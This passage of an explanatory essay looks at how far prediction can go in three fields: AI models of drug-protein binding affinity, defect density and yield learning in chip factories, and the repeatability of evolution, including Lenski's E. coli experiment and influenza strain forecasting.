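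On a benchmark with four proteins, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the measurements. That was close to the correlation for the best simulations, and it ran more than 1,000 times faster than they did. Recursion also tested it on eight of the company's own unpublished sets of measurements. The correlation was above 0.55 on three of them, but performance on the other five was limited.

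Researchers have also checked Boltz-2 against simulations, with conflicting results. Passaro and colleagues had it pick promising compounds for the protein TYK2, and their own simulation method predicted that 8 of its top 10 from one commercial library would bind. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a different simulation method, also the researchers' own, on 38,482 compounds for two other proteins. The two methods' predictions had a weak to moderate correlation overall and no significant correlation among the 100 compounds Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein, though choosing only the top 100 narrows the range of affinities and so lowers any correlation. Without laboratory measurements of these compounds, neither comparison can show whether Boltz-2 or the simulation was wrong.

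In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced a system called IsoDDE. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that IsoDDE beats all other deep-learning methods on three public benchmarks and can outperform FEP without a crystal structure. If this holds for new drugs, researchers could avoid measuring both the crystal structure that FEP usually requires and many of the affinities.

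Outside researchers cannot easily check this claim. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* (2026) quotes the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who called the system a major advance but said that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic Labs has not disclosed what data it trained IsoDDE on, so its high scores could come from a better method, more relevant data or both. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, thinks private data were not essential, because his team is seeing large gains with public data.

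Valence Labs (2026) released Nesso-1, an open model that is faster than Boltz-2, in July 2026. It represents the protein and drug more coarsely and takes about a second per prediction. Valence Labs reports that it matches or exceeds Boltz-2.

Pandit, Koodli and colleagues at Stanford later built a model that predicts affinities without three-dimensional structures (*STORM*, 2026). It combines 15 small neural networks that use only simple descriptions of the protein and the drug molecule. Training them on about 1.7 million measured affinities took less than half an hour on one GPU. STORM takes about 18 millionths of a second per prediction, compared with about 45 seconds for Boltz-2.

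STORM did about as well as Boltz-2 on three benchmarks, including the four-protein one, where it scored 0.71 and Boltz-2 0.68. It did better on a fourth benchmark, made up of newly published measurements for 278 proteins, with a correlation of 0.36 against Boltz-2's 0.30. STORM contains no physics of binding. It relies on similar molecules tending to have similar affinities, and on the fact that such patterns can carry over from one protein to another. Its results suggest that Boltz-2 may also get much of its accuracy from past measurements of similar molecules, although two models can reach the same score in different ways.

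Both models did much worse on the newly published measurements than on the older benchmarks. Two of those older benchmarks, which Isomorphic Labs also used, come from the collection Ross and colleagues put together to test FEP. These two benchmarks contain well-studied proteins with good crystal structures, so they show little about how a model would do on an unfamiliar protein.

### Familiar and unfamiliar proteins

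Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay tested this directly in *MIRAGE* (2026). They work at the University of Central Florida and DeepBio Scientific, which does not develop any of the models they tested. They grouped proteins with similar sequences into families and counted the measured structures with known affinities that a public database held for each family. They then compared the models' predictions with measured affinities.

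The comparison model was a random forest, a simple method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its only inputs were which chemical fragments the drug contained and how much of each amino acid the protein contained. It was always tested on protein families that were not in its training data.

| Structures in the protein's family | Nesso-1 | Boltz-2 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
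| 1 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| 2–5 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 6–20 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 21–80 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 81–300 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| More than 300 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

These correlations cover only a fixed range of affinities, because a wider range in the well-studied families would have raised the scores for those families. Over the full range, the random forest scored 0.41 and Nesso-1 scored 0.32 in families with five or fewer structures. The random forest also scored higher than Boltz-2 on these families, but Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ran Boltz-2 on too few examples to rule out chance.

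The rise in Nesso-1's accuracy with the number of known structures is more convincing than the random forest's lead over it. The 95% interval for that lead runs from 0.007 to 0.167, so the true difference could be very small. The random forest had also trained on measurements from the same database as the test, which may have helped it. The rise in Nesso-1's accuracy persisted when the researchers changed how they defined families, gave each family equal weight, or left out proteins that appeared more than once.

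MIRAGE compares different drugs on different proteins, but a chemist usually wants to rank drugs for a single protein. The database has too few measurements per protein to test such rankings in unfamiliar protein families. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues therefore added one outside case, an enzyme from a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease. The OpenBind consortium released measurements of hundreds of compounds against this enzyme in May 2026. Public databases had previously held only two structures from its family.

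On 643 of these compounds, ranking the molecules by weight gave a rank correlation of 0.47 with the measured affinities. Heavier molecules often bind more tightly because they can touch more of the protein. Nesso-1 did best, at 0.49, but Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues note that its developers do not consider the margin over molecular weight statistically convincing. Boltz-2 scored 0.40. These results cover only one protein, and molecular weight was an unusually strong guide in this set of compounds, whereas it had almost no correlation with affinity in MIRAGE's main test.

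MIRAGE did not test IsoDDE, so it neither supports nor contradicts Isomorphic Labs' results. The company reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as its earlier model, AlphaFold 3, on structures very unlike those in the training data. But that test measured how well IsoDDE predicts the drug's position in the protein, and a correct position does not guarantee a correct affinity. MIRAGE did not test FEP either. FEP does not learn from measured affinities of related proteins, so it could have an advantage on unfamiliar ones if a good structure is available.

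Existing data can solve part of the problem. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues found that Boltz-2 placed the drug correctly in 46% of unfamiliar cases when it was given the sequences of related proteins, compared with 2% without them. Biologists have recorded far more protein sequences than structures, so this information is often available without a new experiment. However, Boltz-2 also had such sequences in the affinity test, and its predictions for unfamiliar families were still no better than chance.

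A small number of new measurements can also improve predictions substantially. Pandit and colleagues tested STORM on ALPK1, a protein that was not in its training data, and its predictions barely correlated with the measured affinities. After they trained it further on measurements of 80 compounds, it predicted the affinities of other compounds for the same protein substantially better.

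## Defect densities in chip manufacturing: constants of a particular factory

Two chip factories that follow the same instructions can turn out different shares of faulty chips, and either factory's share can change from one month to the next. By contrast, a drug binds to a protein equally strongly wherever it is measured, if the conditions are the same.

Chipmakers build many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, usually 300 mm across. Over hundreds of steps, they add thin films, print patterns on them with light and etch away the unwanted parts. An advanced chip contains billions of transistors, and one flaw in the wrong place can ruin it. The defect density, D, is the average number of chip-ruining flaws per unit area of wafer. It belongs to one process on one set of machines at one time, so no physics textbook lists it.

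### Where defects come from

Some defects are particles, such as a flake from the wall of a machine, which can land between two wires and connect them. The number of flakes depends on when someone last cleaned the machine. Whether a flake does harm depends on what lies under it, so the defect density D also varies with the layout of the chip.

The same machine settings also give gradually different results as residue builds up inside an etching chamber and parts wear out. USC Viterbi's *How an innovative California DREAMS collaboration uses big data to reduce failures* (2024) describes how university laboratories struggle with variable processes because they use the same machines for many types of chip.

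Other failures depend on the pattern. For example, two lines whose ends almost touch may merge when the factory prints them, and this can happen at the same spot on every chip.

The last cause is the random placement of atoms and photons. The most advanced factories print with extreme ultraviolet light. At a typical dose, about 20 photons arrive per square nanometre, so a square hole 20 nm wide receives about 8,000, with a random variation of about 90 either way. The atoms and molecules in the light-sensitive coating add variation of their own. Suppose a hole fails to open when the combined variation goes six standard deviations in the wrong direction. On a bell curve, this happens to about one hole in a billion. Physicists could in principle calculate the average failure rate without following each photon, but a 2% error in the width of the variation would shift the threshold by about 0.1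 standard deviations and make the answer wrong by a factor of about two.

### From defect density to yield

The yield, Y, is the share of chips that work. Imagine dividing a chip of area A into n tiny squares, each with a probability AD/n of containing a fatal defect. If the defects fall independently, the chance that every square is clean is (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches the Poisson yield formula:

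Y = exp(−AD).

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of 1 cm² has a yield of exp(−0.1), or about 90%. A chip of 8 cm², about the size of a large AI processor, has a yield of exp(−0.8), or about 45%.

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch can put ten flaws on one chip, which wastes only that chip, whereas ten scattered flaws could ruin ten chips. To allow for this, engineers let the density itself vary from place to place. If it follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, averaging the Poisson formula gives the negative binomial formula:

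Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α).

The parameter α describes how strongly the defects cluster, and it also has to be measured. A small α means strong clustering, and as α becomes very large the formula approaches the Poisson formula.

| Defects per cm² | 1 cm² chip | 8 cm² chip | 8 cm² chip, clustered (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 4% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 69% |

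### Counting defects and removing them

Measuring D takes few wafers. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm², so at 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre it contains about 71. Engineers would find 100 on about 1.4 wafers, and a random count of 100 has a typical error of 10%. If the defects clustered in groups of ten, the same precision would take about 14 wafers, which is still very few for a factory that processes thousands a month.

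Finding the sources of the defects takes much longer. Suppose a process has 500 steps and each adds 0.0002 defects per square centimetre. An engineer would have to examine about 700 wafers to see 100 defects from any one step. Small improvements are also hard to confirm. If a new cleaning procedure reduces the total by 5%, the factory has to run about 45 wafers with it and 45 without it before the difference is twice the random error.

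Chipmakers use the term "yield learning" for the work of finding and removing the causes of defects. They put test structures on the wafer, such as two metal combs whose teeth interlock without touching. If current flows between the combs, something has connected them. Inspection machines photograph the wafer between steps and record anything unusual, and an electrical test at the end shows which chips and structures have failed. Analysts then cut through a failed spot and examine it under an electron microscope. They might find a speck of metal that matches a part in one machine. The engineers change the part or the cleaning schedule, run new wafers and test again.

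A wafer for an advanced processor spends roughly three months in the factory, so a change to an early step can take that long to show up in finished chips. If engineers waited for the result of each change before trying the next, they could try only about four a year. They save time by trying many changes at once on different wafers, and by running "short loops", in which a wafer goes through only the steps being tested. A short loop can produce results in days, but it misses faults that appear only when a later step heats or bends a film on the wafer.

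### Recent figures from TSMC and Intel

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, published defect-density curves in April 2025 for its latest process, N2, and three older ones. N2 was then two quarters from mass production, and TSMC said it had a lower defect density than N3, N5 or N7 had at that stage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that the curves run from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it, and that all of them fall steeply. N2 began with more defects than N5, but its density then dropped sharply, although it was TSMC's first process with transistors whose gate surrounds the channel. TSMC credits faster learning to production volume and product variety, which expose rarer defects and more of the layout patterns that fail.

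TSMC has reported yields for a test chip with 256 megabits of memory made on A14, its next major process. Memory is useful for testing because it is a regular grid, so engineers can use the address of a faulty bit to find the defect. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* reports that the yield rose from over 80% in April 2026 to nearly 90% about three months later. On N2, the corresponding yield rose from over 50% in April 2023 to over 80% a year later.

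By the Poisson formula, a yield of 50% means an average of 0.69 fatal defects per test chip, 80% means 0.22 and 90% means 0.11. If the reported yields are exact, defects fell by about 9% a month on N2 and 22% a month on A14. But "over 80%" and "nearly 90%" are vague. If the true A14 yields were 83% and 88%, the rate would be only about 12% a month. Tom's Hardware attributes part of the faster progress to what TSMC had learned about the new transistors from N2. It also warns that the yield of a repetitive memory chip does not show what the yield of a processor would be.

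Intel gave a rare absolute figure in 2024, when Sell's *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A* put the defect density of its 18A process below 0.40 per square centimetre. By late 2025, Intel said 18A yields were improving by about 7% a month, which it called the industry average for a new process (Overclock3D, *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*). Tan and Zinsner said in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (July 2026) that yields were ahead of the targets Intel had set in March. Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive, put 18A yield at 70% in November, but did not say which measure of yield he meant, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*.

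One can infer little about the factory from that 70% without knowing the size of the chip. If defects were the only cause of failure, it would mean 0.36 defects per square centimetre for a 1 cm² chip and 0.045 for an 8 cm² one. The figure may also count working chips that run too slowly as failures, or partly faulty chips that Intel can still sell as successes. TechSpot gives 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre as typical for mature processes and reports an estimate by the research firm BlueFin that 18A has probably reached the lower end of that range. At 0.1, defects alone would reduce the yield to 70% only for a chip of about 3.6 cm².

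Intel's next process, 14A, is due to enter volume production in 2028. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said in August 2026 that 14A's defects were falling faster than those of any Intel process since 22nm, which is well over a decade old. TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026) notes that inspection has changed since then, so Intel may not be counting the same things as defects. The speed of the fall also doesn't show how high the defect density was at the start.

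Companies can reproduce a low defect density in a new factory by copying almost everything that affects it. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) describes how TSMC uses identical recipes and tools at several factories, much as Intel did under its "Copy Exactly" policy. Nenni's *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (2026) reports TSMC's claim that its factories abroad now achieve yields comparable to those in Taiwan. The defect density of the original factory is therefore a good prior estimate for the copy, but engineers still have to check the new factory for problems such as a contaminated pipe or a badly adjusted machine.

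### A contest to tune an etching machine

Before engineers can reduce the defects in a manufacturing step, they need machine settings that make the step work at all. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, tested whether algorithms could find such settings more cheaply than people.

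The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. Players chose a "recipe" of 11 settings, such as pressure, power, temperature and gas flows. A simulator then returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, all of which had to meet a target. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch another $1,000, based on real laboratory costs. Out of 35,000 random recipes, roughly one (about 0.003%) met the target.

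Six process engineers with doctorates took part. They used their knowledge of plasmas to choose recipes, tested about four at a time, and usually changed only one or two settings. Engineers with more than seven years of experience made the same progress as beginners at about half the cost. The best of them reached the target for $105,000.

Kanarik and colleagues ran three algorithms 100 times each. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. Each run began with 32 random recipes and then tried one at a time. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the other runs continue until it succeeded, at a cost of $739,000.

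The algorithms started without any information about etching, and the $105,000 paid for only about 70 of their recipes, too few to explore 11 settings from scratch. They also did not use the pictures, and because they chose one recipe at a time, each recipe incurred its own batch fee.

The algorithms did much better in a second set of runs, in which the best engineer did the early work and then gave them the results and a smaller range for the settings. About 0.27% of random recipes within that range met the target, 90 times the earlier proportion. When the engineer handed over very early, the algorithms still lost more often than they won. At the best handover point, the strongest algorithm reached the target for a median total of $52,000, including what the engineer had spent. Later handovers cost more because the engineer struggled to get all six measurements right at once, and the algorithm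 was better at these final adjustments.

This is evidence about the value of a prior, which need not come from a person. A current AI model has been trained on a lot of text about plasma etching, so it would start with some prior knowledge. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that an algorithm with a good prior could compete with their human-first method. But they expect that any model will need new data close to the target, where the settings affect one another in complicated ways.

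The cost of running the simulator gives a rough idea of how much an accurate model would be worth. Each simulated etch took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores. Guessing recipes at random would take about 33,000 tries on average to find one that worked, or at most 90,000 core-hours. At four cents per core-hour, the price Koh and colleagues assumed for their chemistry calculations, this would cost at most about $3,600, far less than the best engineer spent. The odds of a random success are very uncertain, but even if they were ten times worse, guessing would be cheaper than the engineer.

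Engineers can't save this money in a real factory, because a recipe that works in the simulator may fail on a wafer. The simulator's designers adjusted it only until it matched the general trends in real data. A talk on the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, calls the virtual environment "not precisely predictive". Real machines also differ, so engineers often have to retune a recipe when they move it to a second chamber of the same design.

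### Simulation and virtual metrology since then

Chipmakers have since begun using newer AI methods in production. Nenni reports that TSMC uses generative AI to fine-tune process settings and uses other AI systems to schedule work and keep machines running, but gives no figures for how many experiments this saves.

Researchers have also combined machine learning with physics-based simulators of transistors and manufacturing steps. A network trained on many runs of a simulator can approximate its results much faster, so engineers can try far more designs before making a wafer. The review *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* lists several such methods, including one that uses GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, to help work out the properties of transistors made from organic materials. However, the network also reproduces the simulator's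 errors unless someone corrects it with real measurements.

Virtual metrology estimates the result of a manufacturing step from the machine's sensor readings. Suppose a factory measures the thickness of a film on one wafer out of every 25. A model trained on past wafers can estimate the other 24 from the pressures, temperatures and gas flows recorded while the machine was depositing the film. The factory can catch a bad wafer before spending weeks on further steps. This replaces many direct measurements, but the sensor readings are measurements too. If workers replace a part and the film becomes half a nanometre thicker without any change in the readings, the model's estimates will be wrong until someone measures a wafer again.

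Such models can also help correct drift. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* proposes a system that detects slow changes in the process as they happen and adjusts the settings to compensate. It would need a constant supply of new data, much as a weather forecast does.

### What a better reasoner could change

More intelligence would probably help most with failures that depend on the chip's pattern, because these result more from the layout and the physics of printing and etching than from the condition of a particular machine. Software already calculates how light will blur each shape and changes the printing mask to compensate. A more accurate model could find more of the weak spots before the factory makes its first wafer.

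A very capable AI could also get more out of existing records. TrendForce reports that, according to Zinsner, Intel began sharing more manufacturing data with its suppliers after Tan became chief executive in 2025, and this made a dramatic difference to yields. Apparently, Intel's records already contained some of the information needed to fix the process, but it took people with other knowledge to use it. Such an AI might do the same more quickly if it had access to all the data.

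Reasoning from physical laws cannot reveal how much residue is on the wall of a particular chamber today. Someone has to look, or a sensor has to record something that depends on the amount of residue. Better sensors could make this quick, and a good diagnostician would need fewer wafers to find the source of a problem.

The time wafers spend in the factory would still limit progress. If engineers needed eight successive full-length rounds of changes to reach a good yield, the work would take about two years. An AI system that found the right changes in two rounds would finish in six months, almost all of it spent waiting for wafers. To go faster still, the factory would have to speed up its machines, use fewer steps or learn more from short loops.

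## Biological evolution: how far history and chance defeat prediction

Nobody can rerun the history of life to see whether it would turn out the same way. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding life's tape to some point in the distant past and letting it play again. Even in a million replays, he doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again".

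Simon Conway Morris, whose work on the fossils of the Burgess Shale in Canada features in Gould's book, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. He pointed to convergence, in which lineages independently evolve similar features. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved at least five times. Conway Morris argued that organisms face a limited number of problems with a limited number of good solutions, so that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited".

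In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out that Gould described two different experiments, one that restarts life from exactly the same state and one that changes a small detail at the start. If the laws of nature were deterministic, an exact replay would always end the same way. Biologists who run such experiments use "the same state" more loosely, to mean the same genes in the same conditions.

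### Chance, selection and historical contingency

Evolution involves chance in two main ways. Mutations change an organism's DNA at random, for instance when a photon of ultraviolet light hits it. Genetic drift occurs because some individuals survive and reproduce through luck, whatever their genes. Predicting a particular mutation would require knowing the state of individual molecules and photons, and on many interpretations of quantum mechanics even that would not be enough.

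Variants that suit their environment better tend to leave more offspring, so natural selection is not random. A forecaster who knew the size of each variant's advantage could predict which would tend to spread. This advantage is a system-specific constant, since it describes one variant in one environment. The laws of physics may determine it, but nobody can calculate the growth of a whole cell from its atoms, so biologists measure it.

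An outcome is historically contingent when it depends on chance events earlier in a system's history. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of wood with a beak and a long tongue. The aye-aye, a lemur, uses its teeth and a long, thin finger, because its ancestors were primates and had no beak. To predict what a lineage will evolve next, biologists have to know what it has inherited. If they don't, they are missing information about the lineage's state, but they can recover much of it from genomes and fossils.

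### Why a good mutation usually disappears

Suppose one individual in a large, stable population has a new mutation that raises its expected number of offspring by 1%, from 1 to 1.01. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, the chance that this individual leaves none and the mutation is lost in one generation is e^(−1.01), or about 36%.

Let p be the probability that the mutation survives for good. It dies out only if the line of every offspring dies out, which gives

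1 − p = e^(−1.01p).

The solution is p ≈ 0.02, so about 98% of these beneficial mutations disappear. When the advantage is small, the chance of survival is about twice the advantage, although the factor of two depends on how much the number of offspring varies. Once 200 individuals carry the mutation, its chance of survival is about 98%.

Suppose that 1,000 different mutations of this kind arise one after another. About 20 survive, usually between 15 and 24. If their advantages multiply, the population's fitness usually rises by 16 to 27%. But if two populations received the same 1,000 mutations, on average less than one mutation would survive in both (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.4). A forecaster could therefore predict the rise in fitness fairly well without being able to name the mutations responsible.

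It is easier to predict which mutations will survive if each one occurs many times. A mutation that occurs 100 times has an 86% chance of surviving at least once. Bacteria and viruses have such large populations that the same mutations recur, which is one reason their evolution can be more repeatable than that of elephants.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations between transfers. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample. They can later revive these bacteria and grow them together with their descendants to measure fitness, defined here as the ratio of the two groups' growth rates.

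Average fitness has followed a regular curve. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fit to the first 50,000 generations as

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095,

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. Fitness rises to about 1.46 after 10,000 generations but only to 1.70 after 50,000. The curve keeps slowing down but has no upper limit. A rival formula, in which fitness levels off at about 1.70, also fitted the data well, so for a time it was hard to tell from the data which law was right.

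When researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the curve without a limit accurately predicted the later gains, while the curve with a limit underestimated them. Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions to test both curves on later samples. The actual gain between generations 40,000 and 60,000 was 5.1%, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the curve without a limit and 1.3% from the curve with one.

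*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model that produces such a curve. Lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, so many good mutations lose to better ones, and a given mutation helps less when the bacteria are already fit. The model explains the curve's shape, but the two numbers in the formula still came from measuring these bacteria over many generations, the first 20,000 of which took about eight years.

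The test also left out three of the twelve populations because standard competitions no longer worked on them. One had changed so much that no one could have forecast its path from the curve.

### The population that learned to eat citrate

The liquid in Lenski's flasks has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot grow on when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on it, and its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other eleven had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations, although it would have been a great advantage.

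The ability may have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it may have required earlier mutations that this population happened to have. Zachary Blount and others tested this by reviving bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replaying its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation had made it more likely.

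Later work, which Blount and colleagues summarise, found a more complicated history. Using citrate would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but bacteria that were rapidly getting better at using glucose would have outcompeted any citrate user. Some of the mutations that improved glucose use then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations, between generations 10,000 and 29,000, made it slightly useful again. By then, improvements in glucose use were no longer sweeping through the population, so the citrate users lasted long enough to acquire mutations that made them much better at using citrate.

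Other researchers have since produced the same ability much faster, sometimes in fewer than 100 generations, by giving *E. coli* long periods with citrate and little else to eat. Blount and colleagues stress that this took prolonged and intense selection. Starving bacteria hardly divide, so even 100 generations can take a long time. The ability was therefore rare partly because of the conditions in Lenski's flasks. A biologist who can choose the conditions can make an outcome likely even if it would be nearly impossible to predict elsewhere.

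### What repeats in other replays

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies of this kind, covering 17 species. Populations that started alike usually gained similar amounts of fitness. They differed more in their traits, and more still in their DNA. In Lenski's experiment, beneficial mutations built up in many of the same genes across populations, but the exact DNA changes were rarely the same. The populations also differ considerably in how well they grow on foods other than glucose, so a forecast that works in one environment may fail in another.

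Selection sometimes erases the effects of history. In one study, researchers moved bacteria from all twelve populations to maltose, a different sugar, after 2,000 generations. The populations' fitness on maltose varied greatly at first but became similar within 1,000 generations. In other studies the differences persisted, especially when the populations had long evolved apart. Five populations of algae that started alike and grew in air rich in carbon dioxide split into two very different types.

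Even an exact measure of fitness is not always enough to predict which lineage will win. In another of Lenski's populations, two lineages competed early on, and the one that was less fit at the time eventually took over. Replays showed that this lineage was more likely than its rival to acquire mutations with large benefits.

The evidence from nature for and against repeatability consists mostly of lists of examples. Convergence has produced carnivorous pitcher plants in several unrelated groups, as well as sabre teeth. But elephants, chameleons, octopuses and humans have no independently evolved counterparts. New Zealand, whose only native land mammals were bats, had kiwis, moas and flightless parrots rather than close substitutes for the missing mammals. Calculating how often a trait evolves would also require counting the lineages that faced the same conditions and did not evolve it, which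 hardly anyone has done.

Close relatives tend to evolve in similar ways, often through the same genes. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reports from a survey of animals, plants and yeasts that similar traits in different species have often come from independent mutations in the same genes. Biologists can therefore use the genes that changed in one species to guess which will change in a related one. Over short evolutionary distances, this supports Conway Morris's view that evolution is repeatable, but the many species without parallels elsewhere support Gould's emphasis on historical chance over longer distances.

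### Forecasting influenza a year ahead

Influenza viruses evolve fast enough for people to test forecasts every year. In the subtype H3N2, about three or four amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) change each year in haemagglutinin, the surface protein that most protective antibodies attack. That rate is fairly steady, but vaccine makers need to know which variants will spread. The World Health Organization (WHO) has to choose the vaccine strains about a year before the season's peak, because growing the vaccine in chicken eggs takes six to eight months.

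*Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025) tested a forecasting model on H3N2 sequences from 2005 to 2019. The model estimates how fast each clade (a group of related viruses) is growing and uses that rate to predict the clade's future share of infections. The table gives the errors for clades that started with a share of at least 10%.

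| Months ahead | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 15 | 75 |
| 9 | 19 | 79 |
| 12 | 20 | 78 |

These figures assume the delays that were usual before the COVID-19 pandemic, when a virus's sequence became public about three months after sampling. Reducing the delay to one month lowered the average error from 10 to 8 points for forecasts three months ahead, but did not help with forecasts a year ahead. Making vaccines faster, for example with mRNA technology, would help more, because the WHO could then choose the strains six months before the peak instead of twelve.

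The growth of small clades was especially hard to predict, probably in part because of chance. A new strain carried by only a few people can die out by chance, as most beneficial mutations do, even if it spreads better than its rivals.

A model that predicts the growth of known clades cannot include one that nobody has sampled yet, so its forecast can quickly become outdated, as the 2025/26 influenza season showed. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* (Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) describes subclade K, a group of H3N2 viruses that became common after the WHO had chosen the vaccine strains. Laboratories in England found no subclade K among the 91 H3N2 viruses they sequenced from early March to mid-May. From late August to October, it made up 156 of 179, or 87%.

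The consequences were also hard to predict. Antibodies from ferrets exposed to the vaccine strains reacted poorly to subclade K, which suggested that the vaccine might fail. Yet in the first weeks of the season in England, the vaccine reduced emergency visits and hospital admissions for influenza by 72 to 75% in children and 32 to 39% in adults, about the same as in recent years. Protection was lower in Beijing, at 23.5% against confirmed influenza in outpatients, according to *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China*. The English and Beijing estimates come from different vaccines and patient groups, so they do not show that the virus behaved differently in the two places.

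### Can AI choose better vaccine strains?

AI models can probably improve on past choices of flu vaccine strains. Gordon's *MIT researchers develop AI tool to improve flu vaccine strain selection* describes VaxSeer, a model trained on decades of virus sequences and laboratory tests. In nine of ten past seasons, its choice for H3N2 matched the viruses that later circulated better than the WHO's choice did. For H1N1, the other main subtype of influenza A, its choice did as well as or better than the WHO's in six of the ten.

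The test used past seasons with known outcomes, and it scored the vaccines by laboratory measurements because nobody had received the alternatives. A fairer test would be to publish a model's choices in advance for several seasons and see whether they do better than the WHO's.

Better data on people's immunity could also improve predictions. Kikawa, Loes and colleagues (2026), in *High-throughput neutralization measurements correlate strongly with evolutionary success of human influenza strains*, made about 10,000 measurements of how well blood samples from children and adults blocked 78 strains. The strains that grew fastest in 2023 were mostly those for which the largest share of people had few antibodies. This relationship disappeared when the researchers tested a mixture of the samples, because a few people's very strong antibodies masked everyone else's weaker ones.

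The result rests on only 12 strains with enough data to estimate their growth, and counting each strain's mutations might have predicted that growth about as well. The measurements also go out of date. By 2024, a growing share of circulating viruses no longer resembled any of the strains in the test. But one graduate student made the measurements in about four weeks of lab work, so repeating them every year would be practical.

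In October 2026, the UK Health Security Agency's *Are we seeing an early flu season?* (2026) reported a mix of H1N1 and H3N2 in England and did not predict which would dominate that winter. Doctors did not need that prediction, because the vaccine covers both subtypes as well as influenza B.

### Predicting where a virus will mutate

It is easier to predict where a virus will change than when. New forms of H3N2 that escape existing antibodies appear every 3.3 years on average, and seven positions in haemagglutinin account for the major changes, according to *Reduced neutralising antibody responses against emerging 2025/26 influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 subclade D.3.1*. H3N2 subclade K has mutations at two of those positions, 158 and 189. Another of its mutations adds a sugar molecule that can hide the protein from antibodies. *Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K (J.2.4.1)* describes a similar change in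 the mid-2010s.

The model EVEscape scores each possible mutation in the virus that causes COVID-19 by whether the virus would still work, whether antibodies can reach the mutated part of the protein, and whether the change would stop them from binding. *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution* (Youssef, Gurev and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of the mutations that EVEscape ranked in its top 5% using only pre-pandemic data later appeared in more than 1,000 recorded viruses, compared with 15% of the mutations that early laboratory experiments had identified.

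This is impressive for a model trained without data on how the pandemic virus evolved, but 1,000 is a low threshold when laboratories have sequenced millions of samples. Two thirds of the predicted mutations did not reach it. Adding sequences up to July 2022 raised the share that did to about 40%, but some of those mutations had already appeared by then, so this was only partly a forecast. The scores also do not predict when a mutation will appear or which variant will carry it.

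### How far ahead each feature can be predicted

| Feature | How far ahead | What the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness in constant conditions | Tens of thousands of generations | Years of measurements on the same populations |
| Which genes will change | No clear limit while conditions stay similar, but without dates | Results from close relatives |
| Which parts of a viral protein will change | Years, but without dates | Sequences of related viruses |
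| Which influenza clade will dominate | About three to six months, with large errors | Sequences from the last few months |
| Which individual will have the next mutation | Not at all | |

A very capable AI could improve several of these forecasts. It might estimate more accurately how much a mutation helps a virus, or detect a dangerous new clade while it is still small. It would still need fresh samples from patients, just as weather forecasters need new balloon readings. To learn how bacteria evolve over 20,000 generations in Lenski's conditions, it would have to wait about eight years or rely on a model built on earlier experiments.

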